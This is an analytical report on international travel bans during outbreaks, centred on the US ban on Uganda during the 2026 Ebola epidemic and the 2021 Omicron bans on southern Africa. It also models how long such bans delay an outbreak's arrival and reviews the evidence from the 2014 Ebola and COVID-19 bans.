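Uganda reported its last confirmed case of the outbreak on 21 June. It had recorded 20 confirmed cases and two confirmed deaths, plus one probable case, who also died. Fifteen of the 20 confirmed patients had caught the virus in the DRC, and the other five, mostly relatives or carers, had caught it from them. Also on 21 June, the US government renewed its ban unchanged for 30 days.

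The last patient left hospital on 16 July, starting the 42-day wait (twice the longest incubation period) before WHO considers an Ebola outbreak over. Five days later the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, announced that it had asked the United States to remove Uganda from the ban. Xinhua's *Africa CDC urges U.S. to remove Ebola-related entry restriction on Uganda* (2026) reported that all 836 known contacts of Uganda's patients had completed monitoring by then. Africa CDC suggested that the United States rely instead on screening at departure and arrival, health declarations, and follow-up based on travellers' exposure.

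Africa CDC's director-general, Jean Kaseya, had written to the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and made the same argument publicly at a meeting of African ministers in Accra: "Being transparent cannot lead to countries to be punished." According to allAfrica's *Africa CDC Urges U.S. to Lift Uganda Ebola Travel Restrictions* (2026), Kaseya opposes travel bans during outbreaks in general because he believes they discourage governments from reporting.

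Uganda's health ministry declared the outbreak over on 28 July, about a month before the 42 days had passed. WHO and Africa CDC recognised its end on 27 August. WHO's Emergency Committee commended the Ugandan government for controlling transmission quickly (*Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). The United States still kept its ban in place. CDC's *Suspending the Right to Introduce Certain Persons* (2026) lists renewals on 13 July, 12 August, 11 September and 11 October, and names Uganda alongside the DRC and South Sudan throughout.

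### Why the United States kept Uganda on the list

Two of the five people who commented on CDC's earlier orders had asked it to treat Uganda separately, citing Uganda's border screening and its limits on passenger travel from the DRC. CDC refused in July, in the Federal Register's *Order Under Sections 362 and 365 of the Public Health Service Act* (2026). It argued that the outbreak crossed borders, so its assessment had to cover the region, and that a single rule for the three countries was the most effective and "administratively practical" approach.

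CDC's August order, *Order Under Sections 362 & 365 of the Public Health Service Act* (2026), gives the fullest account of the government's reasons. In it, CDC acknowledged that Uganda had achieved "successful containment of the outbreak" but kept the ban because people continued to travel overland from the DRC, where the epidemic was getting much worse. Between 13 July and 9 August, confirmed cases there rose from 1,873 to 4,318 and deaths from 672 to 2,011. Health workers were tracing about 78% of contacts, below the 95% that CDC thought necessary to slow the spread. The true number of infections may have been two to four times the reported number.

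CDC also argued that screening can miss infected travellers, who may feel well for up to 21 days, pass every temperature check and change planes in Addis Ababa, Nairobi, Brussels, Doha, Dubai or Istanbul before reaching the United States. A doctor infected while treating patients in the DRC had already travelled abroad before becoming ill and being diagnosed in France. American health officials then had to find and monitor US citizens who might have been exposed, although the virus did not spread within the United States.

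This is a sound objection to relying on temperature checks alone. It is a weaker objection to screening combined with follow-up, because infected people cannot spread the virus before symptoms begin, as CDC noted in the same order. The United States planned to use such follow-up for its own citizens returning from Uganda, who posed the same medical risk as Ugandans with the same exposure.

CDC responded that follow-up takes staff, and that with fewer foreign arrivals, officials could concentrate on returning citizens. It also credited the ban with easing the strain on airport stations, laboratories and hospitals. This seems the best argument for a broad ban, particularly if an epidemic is growing and nobody knows how many infected travellers to expect. But CDC gave no figures for how many people the ban had kept out or how many more its staff could have monitored, so it is difficult to judge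 whether including Uganda reduced the workload much.

CDC also made finer distinctions when advising Americans where to travel. By August it advised them to avoid the Congolese provinces of Ituri and North Kivu and to reconsider nonessential travel to three others. For Uganda and the rest of the DRC it recommended only "enhanced precautions". An American could visit Kampala while following CDC's advice and then fly home, but a Ugandan business traveller staying at the same hotel could not enter the United States for three weeks. The law did not require CDC to ban entry from whole countries, since it also allows bans on people from particular regions.

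The orders had some procedural merits. Each came with a published explanation and an opportunity for public comment. Renewals lasted 30 days, so the government reviewed the ban more often than Article 43 requires (every three months). In the August explanation, CDC relied on WHO for some of its facts but did not say why the government had rejected WHO's advice against denying entry. For Uganda, the more serious problem was that successive reviews reached the same result although its situation had changed. CDC had linked the ban on Uganda to conditions in the DRC, which the Ugandan government could not control. As far as the ban is concerned, a country in that position gains little from containing its own outbreak.

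Restrictions on travel from the DRC became stricter for everyone. In July the US government began preventing American citizens from boarding flights home until 21 days after they had left the DRC, according to Xinhua's *U.S. renews Ebola travel rules for citizens leaving DR Congo* (2026). This removed the most obvious inconsistency in how people leaving the DRC were treated, since citizens and foreigners can both carry the virus. Citizens returning from Uganda could still come home through an airport with screening.

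### The cases that passed through Uganda in October

Cases reported in October gave CDC's regional argument more support. On 6 October Kenya reported its first case, a man who had travelled from the DRC through Uganda. He died in a Nairobi hospital. Health officials identified 135 contacts, of whom eight later tested positive and one died. On 20 October Nigeria reported a case in a traveller who had flown from Uganda to Abuja. The Ugandan health ministry suspected that the traveller had also been in the DRC.

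Uganda responded on 23 October by barring people who had been in the DRC from passing through to other countries. It also required every traveller to complete a contact-tracing form, according to Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026). The ministry threatened to prosecute people who entered by unauthorised routes and asked residents to report them. It evidently thought that some travellers were avoiding the official crossings, which WHO had warned would happen when countries close borders.

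The two cases offer evidence both for and against the bans on Uganda. Neither patient is known to have caught the virus there, and Uganda remained free of Ebola. A ban that covered only people who had been in the DRC would have applied to the man who reached Kenya, and probably to the traveller who reached Nigeria. But such a ban depends on travellers admitting where they have been, or on records that show it. Someone who crosses informally into Uganda by land and then boards a plane there may leave no record of having been in the DRC. A ban on everyone coming from Uganda would cover that person, but it would also exclude a very large number of people with no exposure. The case for including Uganda was therefore stronger in October than in August, when CDC could point only to the possibility of such journeys.

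In November the United States adopted a rule that addresses the same problem without singling out travellers from Uganda. Everyone flying to the United States, including American citizens, must sign a statement that they have not been in the DRC in the past 21 days. According to James (2026), in *New Ebola travel rule kicks in for all passengers heading to US*, airlines must refuse to board anyone who does not sign and must keep the forms for 42 days. Passing through a Congolese airport counts as being in the country, even for a passenger who stays on the plane, and anyone who deliberately makes a false statement can face criminal penalties. The rule still depends on travellers' honesty, but it burdens a Ugandan who has not been in the DRC much less than an entry ban does.

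### Where the restrictions stood by December 2026

The epidemic in the DRC was still growing at the end of November. Xinhua reported over 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths by 24 November. In May WHO had not considered entry screening necessary outside the region, but on 25 November it recommended that other countries take targeted measures to identify and assess travellers who might have been exposed. This advice is closer to CDC's earlier position on the risk from travellers, though it is much less restrictive than an entry ban.

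Some governments that had restricted travel from Uganda began to ease their rules in the autumn. The UAE announced on 26 September that it was easing its measures (Etukuri, 2026, *UAE eases Ebola-related entry measures for Uganda*), but on 11 November Uganda's foreign minister was still welcoming a "partial easing". Either the September change was narrow or the UAE had tightened its rules again after the cases in Kenya and Nigeria. Under the November rules, Ugandans could enter if they had left Uganda at least 21 days earlier (New Vision, 2026, *UAE eases Ebola-related travel restrictions on Ugandans*). This suggests that the UAE had previously refused some Ugandans who had been away for longer than Ebola's maximum incubation period, which would be very hard to justify medically.

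Qatar went further in late November by lifting its travel restrictions on Uganda and resuming all types of entry visa. In allAfrica's *Africa CDC Welcomes Qatar's Decision to Lift Ebola-Related Travel and Visa Restrictions* (2026), Africa CDC credited the Ugandan health ministry's control of the outbreak and the foreign ministry's sustained talks with Qatar. The decision came five months after Uganda's last confirmed case.

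Canada, by contrast, had extended its travel restrictions on 28 September for another 60 days, as CP24's *Canada extends travel restrictions linked to Ebola outbreak for 60 days* (2026) reported. The DRC had passed 8,000 cases by then.

| Government | Measure | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Entry ban on most foreigners recently in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan | Renewed on 11 October for 30 days |
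| United States | Signed statement from all air passengers that they have not recently been in the DRC | In force from 3 November, due to end on 18 December |
| Canada | Travel and immigration restrictions | Extended on 28 September for 60 days |
| UAE | Entry measures against Ugandan nationals | Eased: entry allowed after 21 days outside Uganda, with a separate exception for students who enrolled before June |
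| Qatar | Travel and visa restrictions on Uganda | Lifted in late November |
| Uganda | No transit for travellers who have been in the DRC | Announced on 23 October |

The American ban was therefore due to expire around 10 November and the Canadian restrictions around 27 November. It is unclear whether either government renewed its restrictions.

### Losses and complaints

Ugandan officials say the American measures harmed tourism, business travel, investment and the country's image. They have good reason to think so, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of the losses. A useful estimate would have to separate the effect of the bans from the effect of fear, since many tourists would probably have cancelled after hearing of Ebola in Kampala whatever other governments did. It would also have to account for KLM's cancellations and Uganda's closure of its own border. The DRC's losses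 would be even harder to isolate, because the epidemic has spread through provinces where armed conflict had already displaced more than a million people.

There is also no public sign that Uganda or the DRC requested a consultation under Article 43, though either could have done so privately. Africa CDC appealed to Kennedy by letter, but it is a regional agency, and the article gives the right to request a consultation to states affected by a measure. Uganda's talks with Qatar may have dealt with the same issues as a consultation, but Africa CDC presented the outcome as a diplomatic achievement and did not mention the IHR.

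Under the 2024 amendments, Uganda could have asked WHO's Director-General to help with talks with Qatar or the UAE, but not with the United States or Canada, which had rejected the amendments. Ordinary diplomacy may have seemed just as promising to Uganda.

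## What happened after South Africa reported Omicron?

South Africa told WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, soon named Omicron, on 24 November 2021. The United Kingdom announced an entry ban the next day, whereas the American ban on Uganda in 2026 took three days. South Africa's position also differed from Uganda's because COVID-19 was already in almost every country. South African laboratories detected the variant because they were looking closely, and nobody knew at first how far it had spread.

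### How laboratories found the variant

From 10 October to 15 November, South Africa recorded only 100 to 200 new cases a day. Infections then began to rise around Pretoria, in Gauteng province, at first among students. Laboratories noticed that a common PCR test, which checks for three of the virus's genes, increasingly failed to detect one of them in otherwise positive samples. The earlier Alpha variant produces the same pattern but was rare in South Africa, so scientists prioritized these samples for sequencing, which determines the virus's full genetic code.

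On 19 November, sequences from eight samples all showed the same unknown lineage. Further sequencing found it in 29 of 32 routine samples from across Gauteng (Viana, Moyo and colleagues, 2022, *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa*).

Botswana found the variant at almost the same time. On 17 and 18 November, as part of weekly surveillance, its scientists sequenced four samples from foreign visitors on a diplomatic mission. They told the health ministry on 22 November and the next day uploaded the sequences to GISAID, an international database of virus genomes. Hong Kong also found the variant, in a traveller from South Africa.

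South Africa notified WHO five days after its first sequences of the variant. WHO Africa's *WHO stands with African nations and calls for borders to remain open* (2021) confirmed that the country had followed the IHR. On 26 November WHO named the variant Omicron and classed it as a "variant of concern", its highest category. WHO's *Classification of Omicron (B.1.1.529)* (2021) cited the large number of mutations, early signs that reinfection was more likely, and rising case numbers in almost every South African province. Two days later, WHO's *Update on Omicron* (2021) reported that it was not yet clear whether Omicron spread more easily or made people sicker than Delta, then the dominant variant worldwide.

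### The first bans

The British ban came before WHO had classified the variant and before the UK had found any cases. In *6 African countries added to red list to protect public health* (2021), the UK government named South Africa, Botswana, Eswatini, Lesotho, Namibia and Zimbabwe, and thanked South Africa for its transparency. Members of the European Union's crisis response panel soon agreed to restrict travel from the region, according to Scroll.in's *Covid: WHO classifies B.1.1.529 as 'variant of concern'* (2021). On 26 November, US President Joe Biden announced a travel ban on the same six countries plus Malawi and Mozambique. The UK confirmed its first two cases on 27 November, both linked to travel in southern Africa. The UK government added Malawi, Mozambique, Zambia and Angola to its list, according to its *First UK cases of Omicron variant identified* (2021).

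WHO Africa pointed out that only two southern African countries had detected Omicron by then. Six of the eight countries under the American ban, and eight of the ten under the British one, therefore had no known case. The White House's *A Proclamation on Suspension of Entry as Immigrants and Nonimmigrants* (2021) included them because people constantly cross borders in the region and most of these countries did little sequencing. The suspicion was fair, since a country that does not look for a variant will not find it. It also has some support from Botswana, where Viana and colleagues report 15 further cases, all in people who had travel links to South Africa or had met someone who did. But many countries outside the region also did little sequencing and were not included.

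| | United Kingdom (rules for England) | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Six at first, ten from 28 November, eleven after the addition of Nigeria | Eight |
| Refused entry | Most foreigners who had been there in the previous 10 days | Most foreigners who had been there in the previous 14 days |
| Still admitted | British and Irish citizens, and residents | Citizens, permanent residents and many others |
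| Quarantine for those admitted | 10 days, in a hotel from 28 November | None in the proclamation |
| In force | 26 November to 15 December | 29 November to 31 December |

The American exemptions were broad. They covered the spouses and young children of citizens and permanent residents, and the parents and siblings of citizens and permanent residents who were unmarried and under 21. They also covered diplomats, air and sea crews, members of the armed forces and their families, and anyone whose entry officials judged to be in the national interest. None depended on whether the traveller had been near an infected person. Everyone still had to follow the ordinary rules on testing before a flight.

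### Where Omicron already was

On 26 November, Dutch officials tested 624 passengers who had just arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport from South Africa. Sixty-one had COVID-19, and 14 of those had Omicron. RIVM (2021), the Dutch public health institute, found enough genetic variety among the 14 to conclude that they had very probably caught it from different people in different places. It then confirmed Omicron in two older Dutch samples, taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report to WHO. RIVM did not yet know whether these two people had visited southern Africa. Malay Mail (2021) reported that one of them had no travel history, which suggests that the variant was already spreading in the Netherlands.

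Rudin, Bollen and colleagues (2023), in *Investigation of an international water polo tournament in Czechia*, traced infections among Belgian, Swiss and German players at the tournament in Brno and concluded that Omicron had reached Europe earlier, by 14 November at the latest. They first suspected the South African team of bringing it. But its members had tested negative before leaving home, on arrival and before flying back, and the virus genomes from the other teams did not group with South African ones.

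Rudin and colleagues also conclude that Omicron had been circulating in Europe for several weeks before 24 November. That is less certain, because it rests partly on the estimated date of the samples' common ancestor, and the person who carried that ancestor may not have been in Europe. *Molecular SARS-CoV-2 surveillance in Bavaria shows no Omicron transmission before the end of November 2021* gives some evidence against this conclusion, reporting no Omicron in one German laboratory's records before the week of 22 November. Omicron had probably reached several European countries by mid-November but was still rare.

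Omicron had probably reached the United States as well. Kirby, Welsh and colleagues (2022), in *Early Evidence of the SARS-CoV-2 B.1.1.529 (Omicron) Variant*, describe a sewage sample that New York City collected on 21 November, five days before Biden announced the ban. It contained 12 mutations associated with Omicron, eight of them unique to the variant. Sewage testing can't show that all the mutations came from one virus, but a second sample from the same area a week later gave the same result. American officials could not have known this when they decided on the ban, because the first result came out on 4 December.

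Governments still had some reason to target southern Africa. In Gauteng, the share of COVID-19 tests that were positive rose from under 1% in the week of 31 October to 35% four weeks later, so a passenger from Johannesburg was far more likely to carry Omicron than one from Brussels. A ban might also slow a variant after the first few cases have arrived, by reducing how many more people bring it in.

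### Losses in tourism

South African tourism had only just regained its main markets. The UK had banned flights from the country in December 2020, after South African scientists detected the Beta variant, and lifted the resulting restrictions 291 days later, according to *The political theatre of the UK's travel ban on South Africa* (Mendelson, Venter and colleagues, 2021). The United States had reopened to South Africans on 8 November 2021. The Omicron bans came less than three weeks later, at the start of the summer holidays.

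Two trade associations surveyed their members the day after the British ban. Mendelson and colleagues report that 390 businesses put their lost revenue at 940 million rand, an average of 2.4 million each. Health Policy Watch's *Omicron Travel Bans Violate International Health Rules* (2021) gave a figure of over $63 million from more than 600 businesses, which was about 1 billion rand at the time. The head of the Tourism Business Council of South Africa told Reuters, in a story that Bizcommunity carried, that tour operators had lost about 1 billion rand. These figures are so close that they probably come from the same survey or overlapping ones, so it would be wrong to add them up. The council's head thought the true total could be 3 billion rand.

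Other figures are less reliable. If the bans lasted, the surveyed businesses expected to lose 78% of their trade between December and March, equivalent to about 205,000 jobs. Cape Town's tourism agency claimed that the city was losing about $15 million in bookings every day, which would have exceeded the survey's national total within five days.

It is unclear how much of the lost tourism the bans caused. Some tourists would have avoided South Africa anyway, because it had a new variant and by 9 December was recording over 22,000 cases a day. On 30 November, WHO advised people at high risk of severe COVID-19 to postpone trips to places where the virus was spreading if they were not fully vaccinated and had not been infected before.

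The timing of the first cancellations suggests that the bans caused them. One hotel group told Travel News that it lost more than 4.5 million rand in British bookings within three hours of the UK's decision, two weeks before daily cases reached 22,000. But travellers learned of the variant and the ban on the same day, so they may have been reacting to both.

Comparing foreign with domestic travel is more useful, because the wave affected both but foreign bans did not stop South Africans from holidaying at home. The South African government's *Western Cape on 27% recovery in international trips for December 2021* (2022) reports that domestic air arrivals in the province, which includes Cape Town, rose from 66% of their pre-pandemic level in November to 76% in December, while international trips were at 27%. Nationally, Tourism Update's *December's tourism numbers hit by Omicron* (2022) used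 official statistics to report that international arrivals fell by 33% between November and December, normally a busy season.

Domestic travel fell at first. *Swift air travel recovery in South Africa as restrictions ease* (2022), from the airlines' trade association IATA, shows domestic bookings dropping to 22% of their 2019 level. For a few days in early December, refunds on international tickets exceeded sales. South Africans were probably waiting to see whether their government would order a lockdown. Travel News found that domestic guests filled some of the empty rooms once it was clear there would be no lockdown.

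The bans therefore seem to have caused most, but not all, of the fall in foreign visits. Suppliers told Travel News that very few bookings came back after the bans ended. This could be because people still feared the variant, or because the British ban ended only ten days before Christmas.

Cancelled bookings also overstate the net loss. Income from tourist accommodation was 46.6% higher in December 2021 than a year earlier, before adjusting for inflation, according to W24's *Omicron drove foreign tourists to cancel* (2022). But December 2020 is a very low baseline, because the Beta variant was spreading and the UK had imposed its earlier ban. The industry mostly lost a recovery it had good reason to expect. Nobody appears to have published an estimate that properly separates the effect of the bans from that of the Omicron wave.

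### Did the bans hold up laboratory supplies?

The African Union (2021) said the bans limited southern African scientists' access to reagents, the chemicals they needed to track Omicron and test whether vaccines still worked. If so, the bans slowed research that other governments were waiting for.

The British and American rules did not target goods. The UK's ban on flights lasted less than two days and exempted cargo planes without passengers, and the American proclamation restricted people and exempted air crews. But passenger planes also carry freight, so an airline that cancelled flights for lack of passengers would also have reduced the space for supplies. The African Union's claim is therefore plausible, but it gave no examples of late shipments and no figures.

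Sequencing clearly continued. Rudin and colleagues used 2,252 South African Omicron genomes from samples taken before 3 December, although laboratories may have sequenced many of these weeks later. By 28 December the White House was crediting South African scientists with helping American officials to understand the variant. This evidence does not rule out delays of days or weeks.

In *Travel bans punish countries for doing necessary work to end the pandemic* (Serino, 2021), the epidemiologist Salim Abdool Karim, who had co-chaired the committee advising South Africa's government on COVID-19, said that scientists who should have been discussing the variant with British colleagues were instead discussing what information would get the ban lifted. This is a smaller harm, but it is easier to believe because Abdool Karim was directly involved.

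### Punishment or protection

South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, objected within a day. Its statement *South Africa responds to UK's temporary ban of Southern African flights* (2021) called the British decision rushed because WHO had not yet given advice. A day later, *South Africa's response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021), also from DIRCO, described the bans as "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Both statements accepted that governments may take precautions to protect their citizens.

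WHO's leadership largely agreed with the complaint. In his *Opening remarks by Dr Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO Director-General* (2021) to a special session of the World Health Assembly on 29 November, Tedros said that South Africa and Botswana deserved thanks and that the current system "disincentivizes countries from alerting others". Abdool Karim thought the lesson for other countries was to keep a new variant secret and let someone else announce it. These are predictions about how governments will behave, but South Africa itself reported Omicron promptly even after the long British ban over Beta.

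The White House press secretary, Jen Psaki, replied that the aim was "to protect the American people", not to punish. She accepted that the ban would not keep Omicron out, but said delaying its arrival would give scientists time for research and let more people get vaccinated.

The American and British governments have the better case on motive. They faced a fast-spreading variant of unknown severity, and there is no sign that either wanted to hurt South Africa. DIRCO's assurance on 27 November that South Africa did not allow infected people to leave the country was also unconvincing, because about one in ten of the passengers at Schiphol had tested positive the day before.

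Whatever the reasons for the travel bans, they hurt South African businesses such as hotels soon after the country reported Omicron. Other governments could see this, so the bans still worked as a penalty for disclosure.

Some features of the American ban are also hard to explain by protection alone. By early December, according to the African Union, the UK had confirmed 143 Omicron cases and South Africa 228, yet the United States did not extend the ban to the UK or any other European country. Confirmed cases partly reflect how much sequencing a country does, so the real gap was probably wider. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed repeated testing of travellers instead, as UN News' *Omicron COVID variant underlines need for global 'pandemic treaty'* (2021) reported. The United States soon required everyone flying in to have a negative test within one day of departure, but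 it kept the ban.

The United States also kept the ban after it had lost most of its original purpose. Omicron made up an estimated 38% of American cases by 18 December. The White House's *A Proclamation on Revoking Proclamation 10315* (2021) ended the ban on 31 December. It cited the protection that vaccines gave against severe disease, stricter testing, and the variant's spread at home and in more than 100 countries. The delay may have been bureaucratic, because the first proclamation gave the health secretary up to 30 days to recommend whether to continue the ban.

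South Africa probably could not have avoided the bans for long by staying silent. Botswana's sequences were public on 23 November, and Hong Kong had found the variant in a traveller from South Africa. Other governments would very likely have worked out the connection within days. The penalty for disclosure was therefore only the loss from facing bans a little earlier, which is much smaller than the total loss. A country whose neighbours do no sequencing could stay silent for longer and would have more to gain from it.

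The United States imposed the same travel ban on Lesotho and Malawi as on South Africa, although neither had reported Omicron. This weakens the charge that the United States was singling out countries for reporting, but it gives countries a reason to resent a neighbour that reports an outbreak.

### Compliance with Article 43 during COVID-19

On 1 December Botswana's ambassador in Geneva, Athaliah Molokomme, spoke to the World Health Assembly on behalf of the 47 African members of WHO. Health Policy Watch reported that she called the bans a violation of the IHR and said the governments responsible, 56 by WHO's count, had not followed the rules on informing WHO and giving reasons.

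This accusation is difficult to check because there seems to be no published count of how many of the 56 gave WHO a rationale. The British and American governments explained their restrictions publicly, but a press release or a proclamation is not a report to WHO. The 48-hour deadline for informing WHO of the American ban fell on the day Molokomme spoke.

Every WHO member restricted travel or trade at some point in the pandemic. Habibi and colleagues and Worsnop and colleagues give conflicting accounts, but these suggest that most members gave WHO a rationale for at least their early measures, though often late. Neither paper gives an exact number. By November 2021 governments had been departing from WHO's advice for almost two years without any formal consequence, so the Omicron bans were typical of the pandemic.

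The bans were easiest to defend in the last days of November, when scientists could not yet tell how dangerous Omicron was and Article 43 let governments act on incomplete information. The case for them weakened quickly as the variant spread, and by 16 December, 87 countries had found it. The UK government's *11 countries removed from the UK's red list* (2021) said the restrictions had bought time but were "no longer proportionate" once Omicron was spreading within the UK. By IATA's count, 78 countries still had bans against South Africa on 5 January 2022, when its Omicron wave was already receding.

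## Do travel bans protect the countries that impose them, and why are they imposed?

When the British government lifted its Omicron travel restrictions in December 2021, it said they had bought time. A travel ban can usually do no more than delay an outbreak's arrival. It reduces the number of infected people who arrive, but as the epidemic abroad grows, more infected people try to travel. Before long, as many get through the ban as would have arrived earlier without it. The length of the delay depends on how fast the epidemic grows and how much travel the ban stops.

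### How to estimate the delay

Suppose cases at the source double every *T* days. After *t* days the number of infected people is proportional to 2^(t/T). If a fixed share of them travel to a particular country, the number arriving there each day is also proportional to 2^(t/T). A ban that stops a share *r* of travel lets the remaining 1 − r through. Infected arrivals then reach any given level *d* days later than they would have without the ban, where

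(1 − r) × 2^((t + d)/T) = 2^(t/T)

Dividing both sides by 2^(t/T) and rearranging gives 2^(d/T) = 1/(1 − r). Taking logarithms to base 2 then gives the delay:

d = T × log2(1/(1 − r))

Halving travel therefore delays arrival by one doubling time, and halving what is left delays it by one more.

| Share of travel stopped | Delay if cases double every 20 days | Delay if cases double every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
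| 40% | 15 days | 2 days |
| 70% | 35 days | 5 days |
| 90% | 66 days | 10 days |
| 99% | 133 days | 20 days |

A doubling time of 20 days is realistic for Ebola. Confirmed cases in the DRC had been doubling about every 22 days, based on figures CDC gave in August 2026. Omicron cases doubled roughly every three days in the variant's first weeks.

The formula assumes that cases at the source grow at the same rate with or without the ban, and that the ban starts before the disease arrives. In the formula, *r* is the fall in infected arrivals by every route, which will be smaller than the fall in direct flights if people change planes elsewhere or if the ban exempts citizens. The result is also an average, and a real epidemic may start sooner if a single infected traveller happens to arrive early.

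A travel ban delays the arrival of infected travellers. If the source country contains its outbreak during that delay, some of them never arrive, and the ban may prevent an epidemic instead of postponing it. But a country that contains its outbreak quickly, as Uganda did in 2026, would have exported few cases even without a ban.

More detailed models give similar results. *The Waiting Time for Inter-Country Spread of Pandemic Influenza* estimates how long influenza would take to spread from one country to another if each patient infects 1.5 others on average. The median is 57 days if 400 people a day set out from the source country, 66 days if 100 do, and 83 days if only 10 do. Cutting travel by 97.5% therefore delays the spread by 26 days, or about 5 days for each halving. *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1* also found that the delay grows only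 with the logarithm of the travel cut. The delay stayed under 20 days for every country, even in a scenario where restrictions began six weeks before the international alert.

The simple formula can overestimate the delay when a disease is about to arrive. *Assessing the Impact of Reduced Travel on Exportation Dynamics* derives a more careful version for early COVID-19, when cases doubled about every five days. For a 90% cut in the risk from travel, it gives a delay of about 11 days, while the simple formula gives 16. The paper's estimate is shorter because its calculation starts when the disease could arrive within days, before exponential growth has had much time to build up.

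Bans that start late achieve even less. By the time an epidemic is noticeable at the source, a few infected people have usually left, and the infections they started abroad grow at the same rate as those at home. According to *Travel Bans vs. Other Disease Mitigation Measures* (2025), stopping further arrivals then changes the timing of the epidemic abroad very little. *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures* (2026) reached a similar result by simulating a complete halt to travel, with 10,000 runs for each combination of conditions. If the disease could sustain itself in the importing country, delaying the halt beyond the first few weeks of the outbreak soon left it with almost no effect on how many people there were infected. Countries had less time to act when the epidemic grew faster at the source.

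### What the 2014 Ebola bans achieved

Poletto, Gomes and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the impact of travel restrictions on international spread*, estimated the effect of the restrictions that governments and airlines had introduced by 31 August 2014. They searched Twitter and news reports and found measures by 19 governments, all African, and 11 airlines. They then took a database of the previous year's passenger journeys, removed trips that depended on the suspended flights, and reduced traffic between the affected countries and those with bans. They assumed that no ban could stop more than 90% of travel, or 80% for neighbouring countries, because some people would still get across.

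They then simulated the epidemic with and without these restrictions. For each of 220 countries, they calculated the probability that Ebola would have arrived by 30 September without restrictions, and how much later the country reached that probability with restrictions.

The restrictions cut air traffic between the affected region and the rest of the world by about 60%, but they delayed the disease's arrival in most countries by no more than a month. Europe, which lost about 40% of this traffic, gained one to two weeks. Most African countries lost over 70%. Africa as a whole gained at most about a month, though the African countries with the largest cuts gained more than five weeks. The delay for the Americas was negligible. With a doubling time of 20 days, the simple formula gives 15 days for a 40% cut and 35 days for a 70% cut. These delays are slightly longer than the modelled ones for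 Europe and Africa as a whole, probably in part because the real restrictions came in gradually during August.

These estimates probably overstate the bans' effect. Where reports were vague or inconsistent, Poletto and colleagues assumed the strictest version of a measure. But they did not include the further fall in travel in September, when fear kept tourists and business travellers away. Including it would have lengthened the estimated delay somewhat.

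Otsuki and Nishiura (2016), in *Reduced Risk of Importing Ebola Virus Disease because of Travel Restrictions*, looked at when cases reached other countries between mid-July and mid-September 2014. They assumed that each country's risk depended on how closely air routes connected it to the epidemic, and that the restrictions changed these connections on 8 August. They estimated that the restrictions reduced the risk of importing a case by about 20% in relative terms, but by less than one percentage point. The benefit was larger within Africa. For most countries, the risk was already so low that a 20% reduction made little difference.

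The risk was low partly because few infected people flew. In a 2014 model covered by Live Science's *Ebola Airport Screening Prevents 3 Cases Per Month from Traveling*, an average of 2.8 infected travellers a month would have left Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone by air if there had been no exit screening. Over 60% of all travellers leaving the three countries were going to low-income or lower-middle-income countries. A ban by one distant rich country could therefore have stopped only a small share of these few infected travellers, although their number would have grown with the epidemic.

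A country with good hospitals can usually isolate an Ebola patient and trace contacts before the disease spreads far, as the United States did in 2014. Because such a country is unlikely to have an epidemic, the length of time a travel ban would delay one is arguably the wrong measure of the ban's benefit. The ban instead prevents a few imported cases, each of which might infect a nurse or cost a great deal to treat. That benefit is real but modest compared with the losses of a country whose citizens no other country will admit.

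Bans may also worsen the epidemic at the source by delaying staff and supplies, whereas the formula assumes that growth there stays the same. If a 40% cut in travel slowed the response enough that cases doubled every 18 days instead of every 20, then after about 19 weeks more infected people would be arriving each day than if there had been no ban. Nobody has shown that the bans of 2014 had an effect this large, but even slight damage to the response would cancel the benefit of a ban that lasted long enough.

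### The evidence from COVID-19

The most systematic review of border measures during COVID-19 is *Can international travel-related control measures contain the spread of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It covers 62 studies published by 13 November 2020, of which 49 were models and only 13 used real-world observations. All the evidence on reducing or stopping cross-border travel came from 31 of the models. Most predicted some benefit, but the predicted delay to outbreaks ranged from less than a day to 85 days, and a few models predicted no effect.

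The reviewers rated their certainty in these results as very low, meaning that the true effects were likely to differ substantially from the estimates. They still concluded that travel restrictions may limit the spread of disease across borders. Some of the wide variation in the estimates is to be expected, because a near-total closure in January 2020 should have a very different effect from a partial ban two months later.

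*Effectiveness of international border control measures during the COVID-19 pandemic* summarises an earlier edition of the review, which covered studies up to June 2020. That edition found that restrictions at the start of the outbreak may have reduced imported cases by 26–90% and delayed outbreaks by up to 26 days. Many of those studies did not account for China's lockdown of Wuhan, so their estimates for border measures probably include some of the lockdown's effect.

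The Cochrane review also compared alternatives to a ban. Checking travellers for symptoms or possible exposure detected fewer than 54% of cases in all but one of nine observational studies. Testing detected between 58% and 90%, and quarantine combined with screening between 68% and 92%. The review concluded that a long enough quarantine would largely prevent travellers from spreading the virus if they complied. Quarantine is a heavy burden on travellers, but a government can apply it to everyone without naming a country.

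Closing a border matters much less once a disease is spreading on both sides of it. A modelling study of Finland and Sweden in 2020, described by Medical Xpress (2024), found that closing the border was likely to have a significant effect only if one country had far more infections than the other and many people crossed between them. Sweden had far more cases than Finland, but travel between the two had little effect on the number of infections in Finland.

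The Omicron bans had most of the weaknesses the formula predicts. The variant spread fast, it had probably reached Europe and New York before South Africa reported it, and the American ban exempted citizens and permanent residents. Suppose half of the infected travellers bound for the United States were exempt or came from countries outside the ban. If cases doubled every three days, blocking the entire other half would have delayed the outbreak by only three days. The true share is unknown, and the delay was probably even shorter if Omicron was already spreading in the country.

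The Center for Global Development's *The Updated International Health Regulations Need Better Rules for Travel Restrictions* called such travel bans "security theatre". It noted that 25 countries had reported Omicron by 2 December, only three of them in sub-Saharan Africa. This criticism applies more to keeping the bans than to first imposing them.

### The case for restrictions

Some governments did keep COVID-19 out. New Zealand, Taiwan and Vietnam closed their borders early and quarantined almost everyone who still arrived. According to the Center for Global Development, the three had reported only 197 deaths from the disease by the start of June 2021, in a combined population of about 125 million. Being an island helps, but Vietnam achieved this despite its long land borders. Vietnam later had a large wave. New Zealand and Taiwan kept deaths low until most of their people had been vaccinated,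 so the delay of well over a year saved many lives there.

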